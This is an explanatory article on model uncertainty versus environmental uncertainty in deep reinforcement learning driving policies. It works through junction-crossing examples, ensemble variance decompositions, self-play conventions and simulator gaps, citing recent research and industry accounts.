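# Model uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning driving policies, and why they fail unpredictably

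## What is a deep reinforcement learning driving policy?

A driving policy is the function that maps an automated vehicle's information about its surroundings to a manoeuvre or trajectory. In deep reinforcement learning, this function is a neural network, which turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The network drives, mostly in simulation, while a program scores the results. Training then adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

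Engineers use learned driving policies because they cannot predict every situation a car will meet and code a suitable behaviour for each, as Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) argue in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*. However, a learned policy can fail without warning. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, attribute such failures to limited training data and imperfect learning. They call the problem model uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether what the policy has learned is right.

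### Between perception and control

A classical automated car works in three steps. Perception software turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects with positions and speeds, a planner decides how to respond to them, and a controller converts the decision into steering, throttle and brake. The driving policy is the planning step. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the industry's move from these separate steps towards end-to-end models, which map raw sensor input directly to driving actions.

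The larger network is often still divided into perception and planning. The network in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) has a perception part that extracts features from camera images and a planning head that turns those features into a series of future positions and headings. A low-level controller computes the control actions that would follow this path. The car carries out only the first action, and then the network plans again.

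The split between perception and policy also separates two kinds of mistake. Perception has failed if the cameras miss a cyclist, while the policy has failed if the car estimates the cyclist's position and speed correctly but pulls out anyway.

### One junction, second by second

Hoel and colleagues built a simple example in a traffic simulator. A 12-metre truck starts 200 metres short of a junction where it must yield to cars crossing from both sides, some of them hidden by obstacles. The policy bases its decisions on the *state*, which here is the position, speed and heading of the truck and of every car within view. Once a second, the policy picks an *action*: stop, cruise or go. "Go" aims for 15 metres per second as if the lane ahead were empty, "cruise" holds the present speed, and "stop" brakes for the stop line, or as hard as possible if the truck has already passed it. A conventional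 speed controller converts the chosen action into an acceleration.

After each action, the simulator returns a *reward*, which is a single number. Crossing the junction gives +10 and a collision gives −10. Passing within 2.5 metres of another vehicle lengthwise, or 1 metre sideways, also gives −10, but the run continues. Otherwise the reward is 0. The reward has no terms for safe gaps, priority or braking distances, so the policy can learn about these only through their effect on the reward.

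The *return* is the sum of rewards from a moment onward, with later rewards counted less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Hoel and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.95, which gives the truck its only incentive to cross sooner. A crossing ten seconds away is worth about 6.0 now, and one twenty seconds away is worth about 3.6.

The *value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Suppose a crossing earns a reward of 10, a collision earns −10, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.95 per second. If going now leads to a crossing with 90% probability and a collision with 10% probability, either one after four seconds, the value of "go" is 0.95⁴ × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10), or about 6.5. If stopping guarantees a safe crossing after twelve seconds, its value is about 5.4. A policy that takes the highest-valued action would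 therefore go, despite the 10% chance of a collision.

A standard value-learning network did nearly this in the simulator. With sparse traffic, it drove through the half-hidden junction at full speed whenever it observed no crossing car, and it collided in 10.7% of test runs. Hoel and colleagues had made the crossing cars ignore the truck, which raised the collision rate. Still, the network had learned its task well. The reward function penalized a collision only as much as it rewarded a successful crossing, and driving at full speed earned the highest average reward.

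### How the network learns values

Nobody can supply the values in advance, so the network has to estimate them from experience. In the basic method, the deep Q-network, the network takes in the state and outputs one estimated value for each action. Its first weights are random and its first estimates are noise. Each simulated second then yields a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and for each record the training program computes a target:

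target = r + γ × (highest estimated value in the next state)

If the run has ended, the target is the reward alone. The program adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate. Suppose the network's estimate for "go" is 4.0, the truck goes, the reward is zero, and the estimate for the best action in the next state is 6.0. The target is 0.95 × 6.0 = 5.7, so the estimate for "go" rises from 4.0 towards it.

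Over many repetitions, the final +10 spreads backwards to earlier states. The last second before a successful crossing acquires a value near 10, the second before it 9.5, and the one before that about 9.0. The penalty for a collision spreads backwards in the same way. Because the target is itself partly an estimate, an error in the value of one state also affects the values of the states that lead to it. Hoel and colleagues keep the process stable in two ways. They compute the targets with an older copy of the network, which they update at intervals, and they train the network on small random batches of past records instead of the latest few seconds.

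A truck that always took the action with the highest estimated value would learn nothing about the other actions. Training therefore starts with every action chosen at random, and the share of random actions falls to 5% over the first 500,000 steps. After training ends at three million steps, the truck estimates a value for each of its three actions every second and takes the action with the highest. These values don't show whether the truck met thousands of similar situations in training or none.

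Other policies output action probabilities directly, such as 70% stop, 20% cruise and 10% go. After a batch of simulated driving, the training program raises the probability of actions that led to a better return than expected and lowers the rest. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used version, limits how far one update can move the probabilities. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt et al., 2026) trains a network of 650,000 weights this way. Its reward is as simple as the junction's, with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. A 95% probability reflects how strongly training came to favour an action, not a 95% chance that the action is right.

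### Closed loop and self-play

A simulation is closed loop when the car's actions change what it encounters next. In its post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where traffic moves but does not react to the car. Some tests fall between the two, such as one by Cornelisse and colleagues in which the policy steers its own car freely while all other road users follow recorded paths. A recorded car may therefore hit the policy's car from behind, so they count at-fault collisions separately.

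Reinforcement learning needs an environment that responds at least partly to the policy's actions, because the policy learns from their consequences. In self-play, copies of the same policy drive all or most of the other cars, so the surrounding traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. Simulators can generate this experience quickly, at 300,000 to 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card, according to Cornelisse and colleagues. Developers can also make the traffic harder on purpose. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by the truck-automation company PlusAI, gives the example of ordering 60% of the simulated drivers to change lanes at the same moment. However, copies of one policy can develop driving habits that work with each other but not with human drivers.

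### Learning from human drivers

Imitation learning trains the network to reproduce what people did in recordings of their driving. It needs no reward, and Rowe and colleagues still call it the dominant way to train end-to-end driving models. Its weakness is that the recordings contain few examples of getting back into the lane, because competent drivers seldom drift half out of it. A small error by the network takes the car into a situation the recordings barely cover, the next error is larger, and the errors compound. Rowe and colleagues argue that more recordings alone will not fix this.

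A policy trained by trial and error practises recovering from its own mistakes, but someone has to write the reward, and an incomplete reward produces strange behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may well learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

Inverse reinforcement learning also begins with recorded human driving, but infers a reward from it. The method searches for a reward under which the recorded driving is close to optimal. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that reward to train a policy, including in situations that nobody recorded. More than one reward always fits the recordings, so the method needs another criterion for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any recording because it makes all driving equally good.

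In practice, some policies combine reinforcement learning with imitation. Cornelisse and colleagues train a policy through self-play, with a penalty for straying from a model of human driving that they fit to as little as 30 minutes of recordings. Rowe and colleagues first train a teacher by reinforcement learning on exact simulator data, then train a camera-based student to copy the teacher's trajectories. The student therefore learns by imitation without copying any human trajectories.

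### What "black box" means

Hoel and colleagues use the term for a policy that outputs a decision but no measure of confidence. Waymo uses it for networks that turn pixels directly into steering commands, where engineers struggle to follow how a decision is made. Nothing is secret in either case. The developer can print every weight, log every input and output, and rerun a decision as often as necessary, but can't point to a rule that explains it.

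A hand-written planner might contain the line "go if the nearest crossing car is more than six seconds away". If a car approaches faster than the programmer allowed for, the truck pulls out in front of it. Investigators can trace the failure to that line and its assumption about speed, and the programmer can correct it and work out which other situations the correction affects. In a value network, the same mistake appears as three numbers, one for each action, with the highest number assigned to the wrong action. Thousands of weights contribute to each number, and the same weights contribute to the values in every other situation. There may be no single weight that represents the six-second threshold. An engineer can retrain the network with faster cars, but cannot predict what else the retraining will change.

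A hand-written planner's failures can be traced to specific parts of its code, but that doesn't make it the better driver. Zhou and colleagues observe that rule-based systems often struggle when other road users are unpredictable and react to the car, which is why researchers turned to learning.

### Reinforcement learning in vehicles on the road

Hoel and colleagues tested their truck only in simulation, and much of the research on driving policies is also limited to simulation. Commercial developers nonetheless use reinforcement learning. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its driving software by reinforcement learning in a simulator, where a second AI system, the Critic, helps evaluate the results. Reinforcement learning is only one part of Waymo's approach. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of manual driving and now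 draws mostly on its own driverless miles. The network in the car is a smaller "student" trained to reproduce a larger model, and a separate onboard layer checks every trajectory it proposes. According to Waymo's 2026 account, this layer enforces physical limits and traffic laws, but it is also AI-based and uses reinforcement learning techniques.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system trained through both imitation and trial and error. Its safety case relies partly on a human driver, who must watch the road throughout. In its *Article 39* dashboard, which supports its case for European approval, Tesla describes a network that learns to imitate good human driving. The release notes for version 14.3, reprinted in Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14.3 rolls out with MLIR rewrite, 20% faster reactions*, describe an upgraded "Reinforcement Learning (RL) stage" with hard examples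 from the customer fleet and extra rewards for avoiding danger early. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD 14.3 Launches with 2026.2.9.6 Update* (2026) dates that release to April 2026. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* reports that version 15 has since reached early-access users.

Suppliers describe similar mixtures. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) presents a self-play framework for driving policy, but leaves safety-critical control under formal safety layers. The outer boundary is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of rules for safe driving (Mobileye, 2026). Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* quotes Shashua, the chief executive, calling the framework "fully productized", though the company's first American robotaxi launches with Volkswagen were still only planned at that point.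 PlusAI adds self-play to more than 7 million miles of expert driving data, and checks the planner's candidate trajectories for collisions before the truck follows one.

NVIDIA runs an end-to-end network in parallel with a classical safety system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. It also trained a research model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), with reinforcement learning after the initial training, and that model has driven a real vehicle in a demonstration. But NVIDIA describes the Alpamayo family as teacher models that run in the cloud, so the demonstration is poor evidence about the software that drives customers' cars.

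It is harder to establish how much of the driving behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, because neither Waymo's posts nor Tesla's release notes give a figure. The companies' accounts are also partly marketing. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo warns of the risks in single end-to-end systems, which its competitors increasingly build. Hoel and colleagues' truck receives exact positions and speeds, chooses among three actions, and has learned only from its reward. A fault that researchers find in it may be absent from a Waymo car, or present but stopped by the validation layer, and the published documents do not show which.

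## How does model uncertainty differ from environmental uncertainty?

Model uncertainty is doubt about what a policy has learned, whereas environmental uncertainty is doubt about what will happen on the road, which even perfect training would not remove. The truck that hit crossing cars at the half-hidden junction faced mostly environmental uncertainty, because more training could not have revealed whether a car was behind the obstacle this time. Hoel and colleagues' example of model uncertainty is a policy that encounters a speeding driver after training only on normal traffic.

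Research papers usually call model uncertainty *epistemic*, meaning related to knowledge, and environmental uncertainty *aleatoric*, meaning related to chance. *Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in machine learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2021) describes epistemic uncertainty as the part that further information can reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty as the part that it can't. It gives the example of someone who speaks no Swahili and may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as about the result of a coin toss. They could look up the word in a dictionary, but they have no comparable way to find out how the coin will land.

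Model and environmental uncertainty don't correspond exactly to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Much environmental uncertainty shrinks with more information about the scene in front of the car. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use "model uncertainty" narrowly, for doubt about which type of model to fit, such as a straight line or a neural network. They call the doubt left by limited data "approximation uncertainty" and count both as epistemic. Zhou and colleagues, writing about driving, use "model uncertainty" more broadly and distinguish it from doubt about other drivers' intentions and sensor errors.

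### Five sources of uncertainty at a junction

Other drivers' intentions are a clear example of uncertainty that observation can reduce but more training can't. Suppose a truck is waiting to cross a road, and 30% of the approaching cars turn off, without signalling, before they reach its path. A policy with unlimited training would learn the 30% figure precisely, but it still couldn't tell in advance which cars will turn. Watching each car for a few seconds can help. Suppose 80% of the turning cars have slowed down by the time they are 30 metres away, compared with 10% of the cars that drive straight on. If a car slows down, the probability that it will turn rises to 0.24/0.31, or about 77%. If it keeps its speed, the probability falls to about 9%. On average, the observation cuts the variance of the outcome (turn or no turn) roughly in half, from 0.21 to 0.11.

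The policy still has to learn in training what slowing down means. If it has rarely seen cars turn off, it may gain nothing from the extra seconds. The truck then has both model and environmental uncertainty about the same car, and waiting helps only with the environmental uncertainty.

A car hidden behind a building is a similar problem, except that the truck may have to move to get the information. The policy can learn from training how often cars emerge from behind that building, and the truck can find out whether one is there now by edging forward until its sensors have a clear view, or from a roadside camera. Until then, the sensible response is to approach slowly enough to stop within the distance the truck can see.

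With sensor noise, the truck detects the car but gets its distance or speed wrong. If repeated readings have independent errors, averaging four of them halves the typical error. If every reading is two metres too long, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and the truck needs a better sensor or a correction. Meanwhile it should leave a larger gap. A policy can learn to leave that gap in training if the simulated sensors have the same errors as the real ones.

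Uncertainty from thin training data calls for a different response. Suppose every car in training drove at 15 metres per second or less, and one now approaches at 30. Watching it for longer gives a more exact speed but doesn't improve the policy's value estimate for "go", because the network has never learned what happens when a car approaches that fast. Training with faster cars would help. On the road, the sensible response is to distrust the policy's value estimates, including those for cautious actions such as "stop", which may be as wrong as the estimate for "go".

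The network may also fail to learn what the policy needs even when the data contains it. It may be too small, or the developer may have stopped training too early. More data of the same kind might not fix this error, so the remedy is a different network or training method. Deep networks can represent almost any relationship, so Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect the type of model to matter little and a shortage of data to matter more. But training may not find a good policy even if the network can represent one, and Zhou and colleagues treat fitting error as a separate source of failure.

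| Source | What reduces it | What more training does | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another driver's intention | Watching longer | Teaches the policy to read the signs | Drive cautiously |
| Hidden car | A better view of the road | Teaches how often cars appear | Slow down and edge forward |
| Sensor noise | Repeated readings or a better sensor | Teaches how large the errors are | Leave a larger gap |
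| Thin training data | Training on the missing situations | Helps if it covers those situations | Distrust the policy |
| Poor network fit | A different network or training method | May not help if the data are of the same kind | Distrust the policy |

Environmental uncertainty and model uncertainty can both lead the car to brake. Under environmental uncertainty, the policy can still use its own value estimates to choose how much to slow down. If high model uncertainty suggests those estimates are unreliable, another system, such as a simpler planner, has to choose.

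### Splitting the variance of the return

The total spread of possible returns doesn't show which kind of uncertainty the truck faces. To separate them, a developer can train an ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Each network predicts a whole distribution of returns for "go" instead of a single value. If R is the return and k is a network drawn at random from the ensemble, the law of total variance states:

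Var(R) = E_k[Var(R | k)] + Var_k(E[R | k])

The first term on the right is the variance that each network predicts, averaged over the networks. The second is the variance between the networks' mean predictions. *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) uses the first term for aleatoric uncertainty and the second for epistemic uncertainty. This is because networks with enough data should converge on the same distribution, and any spread within that distribution then comes from the environment.

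Suppose ten networks evaluate "go", with a return of +10 for crossing and −10 for a collision, and no discounting. In case A, all ten predict a 10% chance of collision, so each has a mean return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The squared return is 100 either way, so each network's variance is 100 − 8² = 36. All ten means are equal, so the variance between them is zero.

In case B, nine networks predict with certainty that the crossing is safe, and one predicts with certainty that there will be a collision. Nine of their means are therefore 10 and one is −10, for an average of 8. Each network predicts zero variance, but the variance between the means is (9 × 2² + 18²)/10 = 36.

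| | Predictions for "go" | Mean | Variance within networks | Variance between networks | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | All ten: 10% chance of collision | 8 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Case B | Nine: safe crossing; one: certain collision | 8 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A policy that averages the ten networks would therefore treat the two cases alike. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same point with a coin. Someone who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every possible bias equally likely. After averaging over the possible biases, the probability no longer shows whether the person knows the odds.

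### Why the wrong label leads to the wrong remedy

In case A, all ten networks estimate a 10% risk, and retraining them on more of the same crossings wouldn't change that. Replacing the policy with a simpler planner wouldn't help much if the planner also drove on without checking for traffic, because it would face the same risk from the hidden car. To reduce the risk, the truck needs a better view or a lower speed.

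In case B, the networks disagree about a fact that training could settle. If their predictions really are certain, crossings of this kind either always end safely or always end in a collision, so a single simulated crossing would show which networks are right. A developer who mistakes the disagreement for ordinary traffic risk may instead teach the truck to accept or avoid a 10% chance of collision that doesn't exist.

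The mistake is more serious when many vehicles run the same policy. Suppose 100 trucks each make one such crossing. In case A, about ten collide if the crossings are independent, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 38,000. In case B, if each of the ten networks is equally likely to be right, there is a 90% chance of no collisions and a 10% chance of 100. The average is ten collisions in both cases. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, warn engineers that epistemic uncertainty can make events depend on one another, and that an analysis that mislabels the uncertainty may miss this dependence. Treating a network's share of the ensemble as its probability of being right is a strong assumption, but the dependence doesn't rely on it, because trucks with the same fault will tend to fail in the same situations.

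Confusing epistemic uncertainty with environmental uncertainty also wastes training effort. Depeweg and colleagues fitted a network to 750 noisy data points that were unevenly spread. Epistemic uncertainty was highest where the data were scarce, but total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They then used each measure to choose new training data in three artificial tasks. After 150 rounds, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave clearly better predictions in two tasks and about the same in the third. A developer who picked new driving scenarios by total uncertainty could similarly add more blind junctions, where outcomes vary widely but the policy has little left to learn.

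Epistemic uncertainty can depend on how hard a region is to learn, as well as on how much data the model has there. In one simulated task, an object moved about a square and jumped back to the start whenever it crossed one edge. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in a corner next to that edge, although another corner had the least data. Motion near the edge was harder to learn, so the network needed more examples of it. Similarly, a driving policy may need more practice at a difficult merge than on an empty road, even if it has already seen the merge more often.

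During training, the two kinds of uncertainty can call for opposite behaviour. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2019) presents an agent that avoids actions with high aleatoric (environmental) uncertainty and tends to try actions with high epistemic (model) uncertainty. Trying uncertain actions works in a simulator, where a collision harms no one, but on the road high epistemic uncertainty is a reason to avoid an action.

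Researchers tested reinforcement learning programs on a grid of ten squares beside a cliff. The short route along the ledge had a higher average return than the safe route, 4.8 against 4, but each step on the ledge carried a 5% chance that wind would blow the program's character off. A standard program took the ledge and fell most often. Two risk-averse programs learned the safe route. One of them estimated the danger from the spread of returns that a single network predicted. Early in training, that spread reflects model uncertainty as well as environmental (aleatoric) uncertainty, which here came from the wind. The program therefore overestimated the environmental uncertainty. It took longer to learn the safe route, and fell more often before it did, than the program that estimated the two separately. A ten-square grid is much simpler than a road junction, but a single network that predicts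 a distribution of returns for a truck would mix the two kinds of uncertainty in the same way.

### How a new sensor changes the label

Suppose a truck needs a gap of at least 27 metres to cross ahead of an approaching car. Its radar is accurate in dry weather but reads 6 metres too far in rain, and it rains during 10% of crossings. When the radar reads 30 metres, the car is either 30 metres away, and the truck crosses safely, or 24 metres away, and the two collide. If the policy receives the radar reading but no information about the weather, its best prediction is a 10% chance of collision. Ten well-trained networks would all predict this, as in case A, and the uncertainty counts as aleatoric.

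Now the developer adds a rain sensor and retrains the networks with its signal as an extra input. The radar reading and the weather together determine the outcome, so no aleatoric uncertainty is left. But the networks have seen few crossings in rain. On a wet day, nine of the ten might predict a safe crossing, because crossings at a reading of 30 metres were safe in dry weather, while one predicts a collision. This is case B, and the uncertainty now counts as epistemic. After enough training in rain, all ten predict a collision on wet days and a safe crossing on dry ones, so the variance is zero. Only the policy's inputs and training have changed, while the radar's error has stayed the same.

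Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe the same effect in classification, where two groups that overlap on one measurement may separate when a second is added. They add that extra inputs generally lower aleatoric uncertainty but raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. *JUCAL* (2026) also notes that measuring additional features can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Some sensor noise will remain whatever inputs a developer could realistically add, but the rest is irreducible only with the present equipment and software.

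Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who work on structural safety, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory (their word for aleatoric) if not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote them as saying that the terms are unambiguous only "within the confines of a model of analysis". Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still recommend labelling uncertainties within a given model, because the labels show which ones somebody could reduce.

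Uncertainty can even change from epistemic to aleatoric while the truck waits. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* applies an argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. The chatbot's uncertainty about the answer is epistemic while it can still ask, and becomes aleatoric once it has to reply. Similarly, the truck can reduce its uncertainty about whether a car will turn off by watching the car, but only until the truck has to commit.

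Some critics go further and argue that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. A National Academies Press review quotes a committee on earthquake hazards that attributes this view to leading philosophers of science. The view applies to driving to some extent. The hidden car is either there or not, and the other driver may have already decided to turn, so the truck's uncertainty about both comes from missing information rather than randomness.

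Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept that the labels depend on the setting but argue that the distinction is still useful in practice. They concede that if a system has to decide at once, the source of its uncertainty may not matter. A truck that can only go now or stay put, and that acts on the average of its ten networks, has no reason to act differently in cases A and B. But many systems can delay a decision, refuse to make it, or collect data to reduce the uncertainty. A truck can slow down or hand over to another planner, and its developer can retrain it. For a particular vehicle with fixed sensors and software, the distinction is clear enough to guide those choices. But when a developer is still deciding which sensors to fit, calling an uncertainty "aleatoric" is a poor reason to give up on reducing it.

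### Too many meanings for two words

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) raises a different objection, that researchers use the two terms for too many different quantities and then confuse those quantities with one another. According to the paper, "aleatoric uncertainty" can refer to the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the evaluation data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited training, or the model's current estimate of that remaining uncertainty.

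All four could differ for the 10% collision risk in case A. Hoel and colleagues' simulated cars did not react to the truck, whereas many real drivers would brake, so collisions may be more frequent in training than on the road. A network that can't represent the situation properly might settle on another figure even after unlimited training. The networks' present estimate also comes from a finite number of crossings. Ten networks can therefore agree on 10% when the true figure is 20%. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives a similar example from construction, where engineers estimate the statistics of random wind from limited records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain.

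"Epistemic uncertainty" also has several meanings. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes uncertainty about a network's weights from how much more certain its predictions would become with unlimited data. Different sets of weights can produce the same driving, so a developer may be quite sure about the manoeuvre even when very unsure about the weights.

Even for an ensemble, published formulas can give different values for the epistemic share of uncertainty. Suppose five of the ten networks predict a safe crossing and the other five predict a 20% chance of collision. The mean is again 8 and the total variance 36. Under the law of total variance, differences between the networks' mean predictions account for 4 of that 36, or 11%. Depeweg and colleagues also give a version based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, which puts the epistemic share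 at 23%. Clements and colleagues instead rank each network's predicted returns from worst to best and compare the networks rank by rank. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses the same method. In the worst fifth of outcomes, half the networks predict −10 and half predict +10, so the variance is 100. Their predictions are identical for all other outcomes, so the average variance is 20, or 56% of the total. All three formulas give the same result in cases A and B, where the uncertainty is entirely of one kind. For mixed cases, a limit on "model uncertainty" means little unless the developer also states the formula.

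Some definitions of epistemic uncertainty give conflicting answers for case B. ICLR Blogposts describes a learner that has narrowed its options to two models with opposite predictions. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between the plausible models, it is at its maximum. If it means the number of models that are still plausible, it is close to zero, because only two are left. A truck needs the definition based on disagreement, because the two models can't both be right about the collision. Even a clear definition doesn't guarantee that epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can be measured separately. The same review reports an experiment on twelve estimation methods in which the two estimates rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

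*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes starting from the decision instead. It measures uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best available action. The reducible part is the amount by which new data would lower that loss, which depends on how the data are gathered. Suppose waiting at the junction gives a return of 5. In case B, training that revealed which network was right would let the truck go when crossing was safe and wait when it wasn't. Averaged over both possible answers, this would raise the expected return from 8 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. In case A, more training would add nothing, but a look around the corner, if it didn't reduce the return itself, would also raise the expected return from 8 to 9.5. Uncertainty therefore lowers the expected return by 1.5 in both cases, but the developer has to reduce it in case B and the truck has to reduce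 it in case A.

This approach avoids arguments over labels, but the developer has to specify the decision, the loss and the source of new data, and can only estimate the effect of future data. The choice of data matters even for uncertainty that everyone would call epistemic. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some of this uncertainty remains even with unlimited data of the same kind. For example, if a developer trained a policy for rain entirely in dry weather, some uncertainty about driving in rain might remain however much dry-weather data the developer added.

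Poor network fit is the hardest of the five sources to classify. According to ICLR Blogposts, some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of a given type can't predict. Under that definition, an error caused by too simple a network counts as aleatoric, even though a larger network would remove it. Splitting uncertainty with the law of total variance can also miss this error. If ten networks are all too simple to use the rain signal, they will all predict a 10% chance of collision, and the result will look exactly like case A. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* that the spread between plausible models can be small even when the prediction is badly wrong. They therefore include the prediction's own error in their definition of epistemic uncertainty. They can measure that error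 in their artificial tests because they know the true relationship, but it isn't known for a truck on the road.

*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third category, *ontological* uncertainty, for doubt about whether a model has the right variables. The truck's inputs describe only vehicles, so they would not represent a police officer waving the crossing traffic through. All ten networks could still predict a safe crossing with near certainty, and both terms in the law of total variance would then be close to zero.

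## What does a trained driving policy fail to learn?

The police officer at the junction is an extreme case, and most gaps in a driving policy have more ordinary causes. Training may have included too few examples of a situation, or two training runs may have produced policies that handle it differently. The simulator may have had the wrong physics or the wrong kind of drivers. A badly written reward is a separate problem, because a policy can correctly learn the values that reward defines and still drive badly.

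### Rare situations

Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) note in *TerraZero*, a study from the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, that recorded miles consist mostly of steady lane following, gentle curves and routine stops, while dense merges, aggressive cut-ins and near misses with pedestrians are scarce. Simulated driving can be just as lopsided. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple in the Gigaflow simulator for *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. As the policy improved, orderly driving between junctions came to dominate its experience.

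A policy also learns very little from ordinary driving. In PPO, the size of each weight adjustment depends on the *advantage*, the difference between an action's actual return and its expected return. If the expected return on an empty straight road is 8.0 and the car gets 8.0, the advantage is zero and the weights barely change. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore discarded up to 80% of their samples, keeping those with the largest advantages, positive or negative.

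Some skills still took a very long time to learn. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got past. After 10 billion, cars in the leftmost lane still sometimes failed to merge, and every car succeeded reliably only after 100 billion. In a second test, road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without traffic lights, and the cars needed a trillion steps, or 1.6 billion kilometres, to make left turns and U-turns reliably.

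More training steps help only with situations that the simulator can produce. A trillion steps will include a one-in-a-billion event about a thousand times, but never an event that the simulator leaves out. According to Wu and colleagues, Gigaflow has no construction zones, crash sites or jaywalkers. Their own simulator generates all three, and they tested the resulting policy on InterPlan, a set of 80 closed-loop scenarios built around such situations. That policy scored 70.87 out of 100, compared with 42.1 for a plain self-play policy.

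Rare situations explain only part of that difference. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), who trained the plain policy, report in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that it scored 90 for avoiding collisions but only 61 for driving in the right direction and 11 for comfort. Its reward covered neither direction nor comfort. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the InterPlan scenarios resemble scenes their policy had already trained on. Their result is good evidence that training on such scenes works, but weaker evidence of how a policy will handle situations that nobody thought to include.

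### Different runs, different policies

Training starts from random weights and actions, so two runs of the same program produce different networks. Where training data are sparse, each network's estimates depend on the randomness in its own training, so the networks in an ensemble disagree there.

Self-play gives the runs another way to diverge, because the policy also determines how the surrounding traffic behaves. Suppose two cars meet at a gap wide enough for one. In run A, the cars learn that the car on the right goes first. In run B, they learn that the faster car goes first. Both conventions work perfectly among copies. Now put a car from run A opposite a car from run B:

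| Car A's position and speed | Car A | Car B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the right, faster | Goes | Waits | Safe |
| On the right, slower | Goes | Goes | Collision |
| On the left, faster | Waits | Waits | Standoff |
| On the left, slower | Waits | Goes | Safe |

If the four arrangements are equally likely, a quarter of the meetings end in a collision, even though neither policy ever collides with its own copies. Training each policy further with its own copies would not reveal the problem.

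This difficulty is less serious in chess or Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss and an optimal strategy guarantees its result against any opponent. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that most of self-play's successes come from roughly this kind of game, whereas in driving everyone can win or lose together. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the reward, which many ways of driving can satisfy equally well. They cite the card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy, in which programs trained by self-play developed conventions that worked badly with human partners.

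Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, found an odd convention of this sort in driving. They trained policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to deploy one. They then set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts between two cars driven by the same policy, one on the main road and one on a side road with a line marking where to give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the line from the policy changed the outcome in only one encounter. The cars coordinated, but apparently not by the rule that human drivers use. Because the encounters tested a single policy, it is unclear whether another training run would have produced the same habit.

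### A simulator that differs from the road

A policy's values can be accurate in the simulator but wrong on the road. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real tyre could hold, because the simulator did not limit grip. They added a friction limit and varied each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10% in either direction, without giving the policy this information as input. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle dynamics, because they steered too much or too little.

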